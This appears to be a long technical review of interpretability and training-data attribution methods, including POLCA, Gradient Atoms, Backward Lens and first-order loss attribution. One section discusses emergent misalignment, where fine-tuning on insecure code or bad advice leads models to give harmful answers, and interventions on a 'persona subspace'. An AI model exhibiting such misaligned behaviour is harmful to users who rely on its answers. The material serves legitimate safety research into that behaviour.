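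Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found this pattern in models far larger than those used to test POLCA. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, the loss on a single token typically stayed flat, dropped over a short period and then levelled off. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times, and adding them up reproduced the smooth fall in the average loss. For the tokens they compared across three training runs, the loss dropped at similar times in each run.

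Looking at tokens one at a time therefore reveals some of the hidden learning, even without splitting the loss by direction. But Wang and colleagues fitted one main drop to each token's loss, and a token may depend on several skills. For example, to predict the tens digit of the answer in 907 + 526 = 1433, a model has to add 0 and 2 and carry a 1 from the ones column. If the model learns to carry later than it learns to add the column, the token's loss combines the effects of learning both skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues hope that learning each skill moves the parameters in its own direction, so that splitting the loss by direction separates the skills.

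### Choosing the directions

As in any split by direction, a basis direction b contributes ⟨b, q⟩⟨b, Δθ⟩ to the change in loss, to first order. Here q is the gradient of the loss on one token and Δθ is the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints, so the product is the slope along b times the distance moved along b. Loss Change Allocation is the special case where each b points along a single parameter.

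POLCA works with any set of perpendicular directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose those in which the loss on the training data curves most strongly, because they expected such directions to mark decision boundaries between different kinds of cases. They found the directions from the Hessian, whose top eigenvector is the direction of greatest curvature:

1. At the first checkpoint, find the Hessian's top eigenvector. This is the first basis direction.
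2. At the next checkpoint, remove the existing basis directions from the Hessian, find the top eigenvector of what is left, and add it to the basis.
3. Repeat this at every later checkpoint.

For their arithmetic model, they added one direction every 200 steps and ended with 50. The full Hessian of this model would have about 90 trillion entries, so they never computed it. The Lanczos method finds top eigenvectors by multiplying the Hessian by one vector at a time, and software can calculate each product without constructing the whole matrix.

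The idea that a few high-curvature directions matter most comes from Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*. They found that the gradient soon lies mostly in the space spanned by the top few Hessian eigenvectors, about as many as there are classes in the data, and that this space changes little over long periods of training. They suggested that learning may happen mostly there.

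However, a gradient can point along a steep direction without reducing the loss along it. Suppose the loss is ½(100u² + v²), and the parameters are at u = 0.1 and v = 1. The gradient is (10, 1), which is almost entirely along u. With a learning rate of 0.02, the first step moves u to −0.1 and the second moves it back to 0.1. Meanwhile, v shrinks by 2% per step, which accounts for the entire fall in loss.

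Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, concluded that real networks behave much like this. Training was as effective as before when they removed the steepest directions from every update, a result they had already reported in a 2024 workshop paper. They saw similar behaviour with momentum and with adaptive optimizers, which include AdamW, the optimizer used in the POLCA experiments. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* also treats as established that updates within the steep space do not meaningfully reduce the loss.

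Kangaslahti and colleagues accept that the top eigenvectors probably reflect oscillation, and they offer two remedies. The first is to add directions to the basis checkpoint by checkpoint. If the steep space barely changes, the first few checkpoints cover it, and the directions added at later checkpoints must be less steep. The second is to discard any direction along which the average loss rises over training.

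These remedies make it plausible that real learning happens along some of the remaining directions, but not that most of the learning does. Fifty directions are a tiny part of a 9.5-million-dimensional space, and the paper does not report what share of the total change in loss they account for, so POLCA's parts are not a complete attribution.

### Correcting for curvature

Steep directions are also where the first-order rule is least reliable. In the example above, the first step has a first-order part of 10 × (−0.2) = −2 along u, although the movement along u leaves the loss unchanged. POLCA therefore adds a second-order term for each direction:

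½ λ(x, b) ⟨b, Δθ⟩²

Here λ(x, b) is the curvature of the loss on token x along b. In the example, the curvature along u is 100 and the term is ½ × 100 × 0.2² = 2, which cancels the error exactly.

Measuring this curvature directly would take a separate Hessian calculation for every token, direction and interval between checkpoints. With 5,000 tokens, 50 directions and 500 intervals, that is 125 million calculations. Kangaslahti and colleagues instead estimate the curvature from gradients.

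Curvature is the rate at which a slope changes. Between two checkpoints, the slope of the token's loss along b changes by roughly λ(x, b)⟨b, Δθ⟩. The slope of the average training loss changes by roughly λ(X, b)⟨b, Δθ⟩, where λ(X, b) is the average loss's curvature, which the researchers track for each direction. Dividing one by the other removes the distance moved and gives

λ(x, b) ≈ λ(X, b) × ⟨b, q′ − q⟩ / ⟨b, g′ − g⟩

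where q and q′ are the token's loss gradients at the two checkpoints, and g and g′ are the gradients of the average training loss. (The corresponding formula in the paper's main text has losses where its appendix has gradients. This must be a misprint, since a loss is a single number and has no inner product with b.)

For example, suppose the model moves by 0.1 along b and the curvature of the average loss is 5, so the average slope changes by 0.5. If the token's slope changes from −2 to −1 over the same interval, that is twice the average change, so the estimate of the token's curvature is twice 5, or 10. The first-order part is −2 × 0.1 = −0.2, the correction is ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05, and the total is −0.15.

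Multiplying the average of the two slopes, −1.5, by the movement of 0.1 gives the same answer. The correction therefore amounts to a rough estimate of the path-averaged gradient, using one sample at each end of the interval.

The derivation assumes that b is an eigenvector of each token's own Hessian, which Kangaslahti and colleagues say is unlikely. They compared the estimated curvature term with the true one for 400 tokens and found a typical error of 0.145. They consider this error small, but that is hard to judge because they do not give the typical size of the term.

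In practice the correction changes little. The POLCA paper describes the curves with and without it as very similar, and the clustering results are also close. One likely reason is that POLCA measures movement over intervals of 20 steps (or five, according to the paper's table of settings), during which fast oscillation mostly cancels out.

### From curves to clusters

Kangaslahti and colleagues add up the changes in a token's loss due to movement along one direction, interval by interval, and call the resulting curve the projected loss. It starts at zero and falls whenever movement along that direction lowers the token's loss. With 5,000 tokens and 50 directions, there are 250,000 such curves.

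Tokens whose curves bend at the same time along the same direction probably depend on the same skill, so POLCA then groups similar curves. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups curves that lie close together in dense regions and marks isolated curves as outliers. It runs separately for each direction, so a token can belong to a group for its column along one direction and a group for carrying along another.

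Before clustering the tokens for a direction, the researchers remove every token whose projected loss rises along it. In the arithmetic experiment, this removed an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens. They take this as a sign that any given direction is irrelevant to learning many of the examples, but a rise in projected loss means that the movement made the model worse at predicting those tokens. If a direction improves one skill at the expense of another, the filter hides the skill that got worse.

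### Learning to carry

The main test uses a three-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters that adds two three-digit numbers. The test set contains 1,250 sums with four output digits each, or 5,000 tokens in total. Every token has known labels for its column and for whether a carry enters that column. In 907 + 526 = 1433, carries enter the thousands and tens columns but not the hundreds or ones.

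Clustering the tokens by their ordinary loss curves mostly groups them by column, because the model learns the columns at different speeds, but it does not separate the tokens that involve a carry. Kangaslahti and colleagues measure success by purity, the share of tokens in a cluster that involve a carry, and report the best cluster for each method. They leave out clusters dominated by the thousands column, where a carry is easy to detect because the digit is always 0 or 1.

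| Curves used for clustering | Purity of best carry cluster | Recall | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0% |
| Change in exact loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0% |
| Fisher information | 0.664 | 0.947 | 28.4% |
| Loss Change Allocation | 0.792 | 0.772 | 1.9% |
| POLCA, first order only | 0.948 | 0.767 | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 35.5% |

Recall is the share of carry tokens that the cluster contains, not counting outliers. If the digits are random, a carry enters the tens column in 45% of sums and the hundreds column in about 50%, so a purity of 0.514 is hardly better than picking tokens from those two columns at random. In POLCA's best cluster, by contrast, nearly every token involves a carry.

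POLCA also separated skills in its first few directions. Along the first direction, one cluster was almost entirely thousands digits. Along the second, a cluster of carries from all columns had a purity of 0.90. The third direction isolated carries into the thousands column.

Fisher information uses the same 50 directions as POLCA but only the squared slope, ⟨b, q⟩², so it leaves out the model's movement and the sign of the slope. It finds almost as many hidden breakthroughs as POLCA but separates carries much worse. The late events therefore seem to depend mainly on the choice of directions, as Kangaslahti and colleagues also suspect, while separating the carries needs the signed product of slope and movement.

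The comparison with POLCA put Loss Change Allocation at a disadvantage. To match POLCA's 50 directions, the researchers used only the 50 parameters, out of 9.5 million, with the largest values at the end of training. A large final value doesn't mean that a parameter moved far or affected carrying. Summing the allocations over attention heads or small groups of parameters would have been a fairer test of splitting the loss by parameter.

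The height of a projected-loss curve is not a reliable measure of how much a direction contributed to learning. In one plot, judging by the axis, some projected loss along the second direction falls to about −4. The exact loss of these tokens starts below 4 and can't go below zero, so this one direction appears to account for more than the whole fall. Either movement along other directions raised the loss by a similar amount, or the estimates are too large. The clustering could still work, because it needs only the shapes of the curves.

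### How much the choice of directions matters

Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the arithmetic analysis with two other bases. One consisted of 50 random perpendicular directions. For the other, they used Hessian eigenvectors but visited the checkpoints in a random order.

| Basis | Purity of best carry cluster | Recall | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 3.1% |
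| Hessian, shuffled checkpoints | 0.856 | 0.699 | 30.4% |
| Hessian, checkpoints in order | 0.973 | 0.736 | 35.5% |

Random directions do surprisingly well on purity, probably because tokens with similar gradients have similar slopes along any direction, and carry tokens are likely to have similar gradients. Most of the information that identifies carry tokens would then be in the gradients, and almost any direction would reveal some of it.

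This result also affects the comparison with exact loss. Each token has only one exact loss curve, so the exact-loss method clusters the tokens once, which produced two clusters. POLCA clusters them separately for every direction it keeps, and the table reports the best cluster from all of them. Luck alone could hardly produce 0.973, since a cluster needs at least 150 tokens and fewer than half of all tokens are carries. But POLCA still has more chances to find a direction that happens to separate the carries. The random basis has the same number of chances, so the gap between 0.902 and 0.973 is a fairer measure of what the Hessian adds.

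Even that gap of 0.07 may be mostly noise. Shuffling the checkpoints lowered the purity by 0.12 to 0.856, below the random basis, although the Hessians came from the same training run. If checkpoint order can change the result that much, the gap is not strong evidence, and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs. However, the ordered Hessian basis also had higher purity in the second- and third-best clusters, at 0.946 and 0.903 compared with 0.858 and 0.838 for random directions.

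The researchers also chose the clustering settings that worked best for the arithmetic model and picked the Hessian basis after trying several others on it. Because they tuned the method on this task, its advantage would probably be smaller on a new one.

The evidence for hidden breakthroughs is stronger, because the researchers find about ten times as many with either Hessian basis as with random directions. To date a breakthrough, they compare a curve's change over the next 100 steps with its change over the previous 100, and choose the step where the difference is largest. A cluster counts as having a hidden breakthrough if its tokens' breakthroughs occur, on average, after step 1,000, by which point the average exact loss has levelled off.

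This definition has two weaknesses. For a curve that stays at 2, drops to 1 and stays there, the printed formula gives a negative value where the drop begins and a positive one where it ends. It would therefore date a breakthrough by its end, so a drop that began before step 1,000 could count as late. The definition also sets no minimum size for the bend, and every curve has a sharpest bend, even if it is tiny.

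Random noise doesn't explain the 35.5% well, though. In a curve of pure noise, the sharpest bend would be equally likely at any of the 10,000 steps, so it would usually come after step 1,000. Random directions would then have produced late dates for nearly all clusters, but they did so for only 3.1%.

A more plausible concern is that, because of how they were chosen, most of the Hessian directions in the basis may show late activity whether or not the model is learning a skill. About 45 of the 50 come from checkpoints after step 1,000, and each was selected because the loss curved strongly along it at that point. The 35.5% therefore supports the claim that a flat loss curve hides late changes, but only the carry labels can show that any of these changes correspond to a skill.

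### Grammar in Wikipedia text

To test POLCA on real language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. They measured POLCA every 200 steps on 12,600 tokens. They report using 30 directions, one every 750 steps, but 14,000 steps at that spacing would give only about 19, so one of the figures is probably wrong. The 2024 workshop version of the paper, *Loss in the Crowd*, covered only arithmetic.

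Natural text has no ready-made list of skills to compare with the clusters, so the researchers labelled each cluster by grammar. A program tagged every token and the three before it with a grammatical category, such as noun or punctuation. If one or two tags covered at least 70% of a cluster at one of these four positions, the cluster received a simple label, such as "token after punctuation". They then read the ten examples closest to each cluster's centre and refined the labels by hand.

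They discarded four directions along which the average loss rose. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The clusters included commas after a parenthetical phrase, the word "of", parts of foreign names, and words such as "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Clustering by exact loss gave only two groups, one of padding tokens (fillers that make texts the same length) and one of tokens that continue a noun.

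One direction produced two opposing clusters. The first contained what the researchers call appositive noun phrases, which rename the thing just mentioned, as in "a diaeresis, a type of diacritic". The second contained similar phrases that follow a comma but do not rename anything, such as items in a list. When the projected loss of one cluster fell, that of the other tended to rise by a smaller amount. This would make sense if the model temporarily favoured one construction at the other's expense while learning to tell them apart. However, the labels are loose, since two of the three examples printed for the appositive cluster are titles that continue after a colon.

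The 22 out of 26 is hard to interpret because the researchers did not run random directions on the English model as a control, and the labelling rule is easy to satisfy. A direction qualifies if any of its clusters passes, and nouns and punctuation are common enough in Wikipedia that a cluster could pass without reflecting a skill. Several of the clusters shown consist of repeated line breaks or padding. Kangaslahti and colleagues point out that the rule may also miss real skills, because many things a model learns do not correspond to parts of speech.

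The effects are also small. Judging by the plot axes, the projected losses of the two mirrored clusters change by about 0.1, while the model's loss starts above 10. A sudden bend of this size may mark the start of something interesting, but it accounts for very little of what the model learned.

### Larger models and a missing experiment

Applying POLCA to a large model would require many Hessian calculations and closely spaced checkpoints. If a breakthrough takes 100 steps and the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, as they mostly are for the Pythia models, its curve would show one drop between two points, with little detail about when or how quickly it happened. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that choosing directions that need less compute would have a limited effect on cluster quality. Their control supports this for purity, but POLCA missed nearly all the late breakthroughs when it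 used random directions, which need the least compute, and the shuffled basis needs as many Hessian calculations as the original.

High curvature may not be the right criterion for choosing directions. The researchers note that one Hessian eigenvector could mix several concepts, just as one parameter can, and that non-perpendicular directions might separate concepts more cleanly. They consider the best basis an open question. One alternative is to take the directions from the training gradients.

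Kangaslahti and colleagues also hope that the directions will show where in the network a skill is stored, but they did not test this by changing the model. Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the timing of drops in single-token loss, to change how a model was trained. They estimated when a 290-million-parameter model learns each token, then resumed training from step 2,000 with more weight on texts with many tokens that the model was expected to learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The loss on validation data fell 11% faster. This shows that the timing of these drops is useful for choosing data, but the experiment did not test the directions.

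A comparable test of POLCA would undo the trained arithmetic model's total movement along the direction that separates carries. If the model learned to carry by moving along that direction, it should then make mistakes in columns that receive a carry and still get most of the others right.

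## Directions found in the training gradients themselves

POLCA takes its directions from the curvature of the loss and measures the loss on a chosen token along them. One can also start with the training gradients, look for directions that stand out, and then work out which behaviour they affect. This could reveal changes that nobody thought to look for. The last step is the hard part, because a direction in parameter space can't be interpreted until it is linked to what the model does.

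### The "war" neuron

One early experiment used the simplest kind of direction, a single parameter. The researchers trained small three-layer language models on Wikipedia articles using plain SGD. At every step, they recorded how far each training text moved each non-embedding parameter. These records took up 882 gigabytes.

The researchers kept the 1,000 largest parameter movements at each step. For each parameter, they collected the texts responsible for its large movements and looked for words that were unusually common in them. Parameters of the same neuron (a single unit of an MLP layer) often stood out together, so they pooled the texts by neuron. One neuron in the last layer moved sharply for texts containing "war", and another for texts containing "season", "league" and "game".

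To test these associations, they set a neuron's weights to zero and checked which next-word predictions changed. In 232 places, the model predicted "war" with the first neuron, without it, or both. Removing the neuron changed the prediction in 130 of these places (56%), usually to "war", so the neuron's main effect seems to have been to suppress that word. For the sports neuron, the share was only about 14% for each of the three words. The neurons' activations alone had not revealed either association.

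Zeroing a neuron is a blunt way to test its link to behaviour, because it removes everything the neuron does, including anything it did before the large movements. Predictions of "brigade", which the method had not flagged, changed as often as predictions of "war". The method also selects parameters by how far they moved, without a query gradient, and a parameter can move far without affecting the output much.

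In total, the researchers linked 23 neurons to specific words, about 2% of those in the MLP layers. None were in the first two layers, and the method found nothing in the attention layers. It would also miss a skill that the model learns by changing many parameters slightly, because no single change would stand out.

### Reading gradients as words

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows how to interpret the gradient of a whole weight matrix. For one token, this gradient is the outer product of two vectors: the layer's input x and the gradient δ of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For a prompt of n tokens, it is the sum of n such products. A ten-token prompt therefore gives only ten pairs of vectors to examine, even though an MLP matrix may have thousands of neurons.

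Katz and colleagues read these vectors with the logit lens, which passes a vector through the model's output matrix to see which vocabulary items score highest. In one example, they changed the model's completion of "Lionel Messi plays for" to "Paris". The gradient of the first MLP matrix contained copies of the layer's inputs, which the lens decoded as "team". The gradient of the second matrix pointed towards the embedding of "Paris". They call this mechanism "imprint and shift", because training makes the first matrix respond to the prompt and the second move the output towards the new answer.

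The shift follows from the formula for the loss. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.02 and "Barcelona" 0.6. The gradient passed back through the output matrix is a weighted sum of token embeddings, with a weight of −0.98 for "Paris" and +0.6 for "Barcelona". Gradient descent subtracts this sum, which adds the embedding of "Paris" and removes some of "Barcelona". Finding "Paris" in the gradient near the output is therefore expected from the formula and is weak evidence about the model. The word, or related ones such as "Macron", also appeared across most of the other layers, which is more informative. The gradients in the earliest layers were harder to read.

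Katz and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention. They skipped the gradient calculation and added the product of the last token's input and the target's embedding to one MLP matrix. On 1,000 factual edits to GPT-2 XL, this produced the new answer 99.4% of the time, as often as ROME, an established editing method. On paraphrased prompts, it succeeded 41.6% of the time, compared with 71.9% for ROME. The direction therefore changes the answer to a given prompt, but often without changing the underlying fact.

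All of this concerns single edits with plain SGD. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient matrix separately, so the update is no longer a sum of n readable pairs. Ordinary training also combines many texts, and reading them one at a time doesn't show what they have in common.

### Gradient Atoms

J Rosser's *Gradient Atoms* looks for directions that many training texts share. The idea is that a model learns arithmetic from what many arithmetic examples have in common, rather than from any single one.

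Rosser fine-tuned the language model Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, here 136 matrices with 2.2 million parameters. Rosser calculated the loss gradient for each pair, then had to deal with the few steep directions that dominate such gradients.

The remedy is a preconditioner based on EK-FAC, an approximation of the loss's curvature. A full curvature matrix for 2.2 million parameters would have nearly 5 trillion entries. EK-FAC treats each weight matrix separately and builds its directions from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's typical inputs and the other the typical gradients at its outputs. It then uses the average squared size of the gradients along each direction as the curvature. Its main weakness is that it corrects the scale of each direction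 but not the direction itself, as the 2025 paper *Better Hessians Matter* notes.

Rosser divided each gradient's component along a direction by the square root of the curvature in that direction. In the earlier example with the loss ½(100u² + v²), the gradient was (10, 1), almost entirely along the steep direction u. Dividing by the square roots of 100 and 1 gives (1, 1), so both directions count equally. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) show why the square root is a natural choice in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. Scaling both gradients in an inner product this way divides each direction's contribution by its full curvature, as influence functions do.

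To save space, Rosser kept only the 50 highest-curvature directions for each matrix, which left 6,800 numbers per document. The scaling evens out the remaining directions, but dropping the flatter ones loses anything the model learns along them.

The next step, sparse dictionary learning, finds a set of directions, called atoms, such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates each gradient. For example, the gradient for a question about whether 7 + 5 is 12 might combine an arithmetic atom with a yes/no atom. Rosser scaled every gradient to length one and set the number of atoms to 500. A penalty on nonzero weights controls how many documents use each atom. At a penalty of 0.01, a typical atom was active in about 2,500 documents and mixed unrelated tasks. At 1.0, every weight was zero. Rosser chose 0.1, which gave about 100 documents per atom.

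These gradients come from the finished model, so they show how further training on each document would change it. This may differ from how the documents changed it during the original training. Pruthi and colleagues found with TracIn that gradients at the end of training can contain little information about how a model learned.

### Which atoms are interpretable

Rosser gave each atom a coherence score to find the most promising ones. The score is the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 documents that use the atom most. It would be 1 if the gradients all pointed the same way and about 0 if they were unrelated.

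Only 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5:

- short factual questions (0.725)
- grammar editing (0.672)
- yes/no questions (0.647)
- simple arithmetic (0.643)
- sorting things into categories (0.614)

Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and the remaining 457 scored below 0.1. *Gradient Atoms* describes most of the atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures.

The labels come from reading the top 20 documents for each of the 50 most coherent atoms. The other 450 have no published description. Some of the 50 are mixtures, such as the ninth-ranked atom, which combines code, translations and set operations. Most of the labels describe types of task, such as summarising or writing code, and few describe topics such as science or history, perhaps partly because the data was a collection of tasks.

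Coherence is also an imperfect guide. It is computed on the original gradients to check that an atom isn't an artefact of the projection, but steep directions dominate those gradients, which is why they needed preconditioning. Short, formulaic answers probably produce similar gradients whatever the model has learned about the task. The paper does not report the coherence of 20 documents picked at random, so it is unclear how meaningful a score of 0.1 is.

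### Steering with five atoms

A label describes the documents that use an atom, not the atom's effect on the model. To test that effect, Rosser converted five atoms back into parameter changes and added them to or subtracted them from the model at five strengths. For each atom, a simple text-matching program checked the answers to 100 questions for the labelled behaviour, which about 60 of the questions invited. The table shows the highest and lowest rates of that behaviour for each atom across all ten versions of the model.

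| Atom | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is convincing, because damaging a model at random is unlikely to make it write bullet points. The falls are weaker evidence, because a large enough change in almost any direction will disrupt a specific format. The model stopped making sense when Rosser applied the yes/no atom at high strength. With the third atom (which the paper calls "systematic refusal", although it has nothing to do with harmful requests), the model replied "Okay." to incomplete instructions. Steering with random directions of the same size would show how much of each fall is specific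 to the atom, but the paper doesn't report this control.

Rosser chose the five atoms to cover a range of coherence scores and behaviours. All five were among the 50 labelled atoms, so nobody knows whether the other 450 can steer the model. Some might, because the bulleted-list atom had by far the largest positive effect of the five despite having one of the lowest coherence scores.

An intervention links these five atoms to behaviour, but the only link for the other 45 labelled atoms is a human description. No inner product with a query gradient has been calculated for any of the 500 atoms, though this would take little compute. For example, an atom's inner product with the gradient of the model's preference for starting a line with a bullet point could predict the steering effect before anyone changed the model. Taking each atom's inner product with the actual fine-tuning update would show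 whether training moved the model along that direction. Steering cannot show this, since Gemma could presumably write bulleted lists before Rosser fine-tuned it.

### The first Adam step and emergent misalignment

A study of emergent misalignment does calculate an inner product of this kind. Betley and colleagues discovered the phenomenon in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

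*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examines whether the first training step already pushes a model towards such answers. The direction comes from the training data, as in the methods above, but the behaviour is chosen in advance.

Adam's first step is close to −η times the sign of each parameter's gradient. Its two running averages contain only one gradient at that point, so Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its own size. According to *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Adam behaves similarly throughout early training if the learning rate is small, and fine-tuning with the signs alone performs about as well as Adam.

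For a dataset D with average loss L_D, Nadaf defines the direction of the first step as

u_D = −sign(∇L_D)

using a gradient from 64 examples. Keeping only the signs stops a dataset from looking more influential merely because the model finds it more surprising. The cost is that tiny gradients, which may be mostly noise, count as much as large ones.

The query is a margin. For each of 195 pairs of answers to questions unrelated to the training data, it is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length:

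Mᵢ = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

The statistic is the inner product of the margin's gradient with the first step:

R₁ = ⟨∇Mᵢ, u_D⟩

This is the first-order rule with q = ∇Mᵢ and Δθ = ηu_D. A positive value means the step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf compared several directions by their average cosine similarity with the margin's gradient:

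| Direction | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| First step on the misaligned answers themselves | 0.073 |
| First step on insecure code, with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.032 |
| First step on harmless chat | 0.024 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.019 |
| First step on secure code | 0.018 |
| First step on insecure code, presented as educational | 0.018 |
| Whole updates of three misaligned models | 0.003–0.004 |
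| Random signs | 0.000003 |

Every first step on real text pushes the margin towards misalignment, and harmless chat pushes it further than insecure code does, so the absolute value doesn't indicate whether a dataset is harmful. Nadaf doesn't know what causes this shared push. The informative comparison is between the two presentations of the same code. The insecure version had the higher R₁ in 69% of the 75 groups of related questions. The difference was only about 7% of the shared push, but very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.0001).

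Nadaf calls u_D "the literal first optimizer step", which may not be quite right. The fine-tuning runs used LoRA, but u_D appears to cover about 10 billion of the model's original weights. The first step of a LoRA run would move those weights differently.

### What the first step predicts

Nadaf tested whether R₁ predicts how real training changes the margins by fine-tuning the model three times on each version of the code and measuring the margins at six points up to step 375. Across the 75 groups of questions, the correlation between R₁ and the actual change in margin was between 0.77 and 0.80.

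The forecast is as accurate at step 375 as at step 20, but this is less impressive than it looks because the margins hardly moved in between. For insecure code, the average rise was 37.4 at step 20 and 39.5 at step 375, so predicting the end of training was barely harder than predicting the first 20 steps.

R₁ mostly identifies questions whose margins move easily under any fine-tuning, so the correlation doesn't show that it detects harmful data either. R₁ for one version of the code predicts the changes caused by the other nearly as well. Answer length could explain part of this. A log-probability is a sum over tokens, so longer answers tend to have both larger gradients and larger changes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that much depends on the question. They could predict a model's alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from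 its activations on the evaluation prompts before it.

The models' answers did not reflect the small difference between the two versions. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the opposite of what R₁ suggests.

The low cosines for the three finished models are also a reason for caution about first-order estimates. These models were broadly misaligned, yet the cosines between their updates and the direction towards the misaligned answers were five to seven times smaller than the cosine for the first step on insecure code. The comparison is not exact, since the three models were trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. But the gradient at the start of training describes only the effect of small changes to the initial weights, so a path-averaged gradient would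 be a better test of a long update.

### Interventions on a different object

The same study also reports interventions, which provide much stronger evidence but test something other than u_D. Nadaf ran the original model on identical text under two prompts, one describing the writer as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations defined a "persona subspace" of up to four directions at each of three layers.

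Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding its main direction to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning, raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%.

These results are good evidence that the subspace matters, but R₁ does not involve it. R₁ compares the first step with the gradient of the margin, and a step could raise the margin without acting through the subspace. Nadaf also removed the subspace from the weight gradients, so that training could not move the targeted weights along those directions. This had no effect: 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Directions that control a behaviour in a model's activations may therefore be the wrong ones to look for in its updates.

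It is also unclear what the successful intervention removed. The model no longer gave the narrow bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have lost the ability to represent a reckless character at all.

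## What different queries and splits reveal about the same update

Researchers have tried these methods on different models, data and behaviours, so it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from the choice of query or split. This is easier to see in a model with only two parameters, where we can keep the update fixed and change one choice at a time.

### One update measured in three ways

A logistic model predicts whether a label is 0 or 1. It multiplies each number in the input by a parameter, adds the results to get a logit z, and converts z into the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that the label is 1. Suppose its parameters are (4.6, 0). Example A has the input (1, 0) and example B has the input (0, 1), so A's logit is the first parameter and B's is the second. Both have the label 1. The model gives A's label a probability of 0.99, so it has already learned A, but it gives B's label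 a probability of only 0.5.

Now a training step on other data changes the parameters by (0.4, −0.1). A query can be any function that maps a model to a single number. *MAGIC* (2025) calls this a measurement function. The table shows the first-order changes in three common queries.

| Query | Example A | Example B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.15 |
| Probability of the right label | +0.004 | −0.025 | −0.011 |
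| Loss | −0.004 | +0.050 | +0.023 |

The average logit went up, which suggests that the step helped, but the average loss also went up, which suggests that it did harm. A's logit changed four times as much as B's, while B's loss changed about 13 times as much as A's. The first-order rule doesn't cause this disagreement, since the true changes in loss are −0.003 for A and +0.051 for B.

### Why learned examples have small loss gradients

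When the label is 1, the loss is −log p, which equals log(1 + e^(−z)). Its slope with respect to the logit is −e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)), or −(1 − p). By the chain rule,

∇ℓ = −(1 − p) ∇z

The loss gradient is therefore the prediction gradient multiplied by the remaining error, with a minus sign because a higher logit lowers the loss. The remaining error is about 0.01 for A and 0.5 for B, so A's logit change of +0.4 becomes a loss change of −0.004, and B's logit change of −0.1 becomes a loss change of +0.05.

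If B's label were 0, the slope would be +p, and the same fall in its logit would lower its loss by 0.05. A logit query ignores the label, and Pruthi and colleagues say the same of representer points. If the model's prediction is wrong, a training example that supports that prediction raises the loss.

The logit has another weakness in language models, which choose between many tokens. An answer's logit can rise without its probability changing, because adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities the same. The log-odds of an answer, log(p/(1 − p)), avoids this problem because it compares the answer with all the alternatives together. With only two answers, it equals the logit of the logistic model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of the usual loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, however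 many answers there are.

The gradient of the squared error also fades as the model approaches the right answer. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses the absolute error as its query for regression and the log-odds for most classification tasks, and neither gradient fades in this way. For GPT-2, however, the paper uses the training loss.

When both the training signal and the query are losses, the remaining error enters twice. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula from Ren and Sutherland (2024) for the effect of one SGD step on another example's log-probabilities. It multiplies a factor for the queried example's current probabilities, a similarity between the two examples' logit gradients, and the loss gradient at the training example's logits. In the logistic model, if both labels are 1, the queried loss changes by

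−η (1 − p′)(1 − p) ⟨∇z′, ∇z⟩

where p′ and z′ belong to the queried example. If both probabilities are 0.5, the two errors multiply to 0.25. If both are 0.99, they multiply to 0.0001, so the same similarity between the examples counts 2,500 times less.

A training example that the model already predicts confidently pushes the parameters less, so an account of the actual update has to keep that example's error factor, 1 − p. The query's error factor, 1 − p′, appears only because the query is a loss, and a log-odds query removes it.

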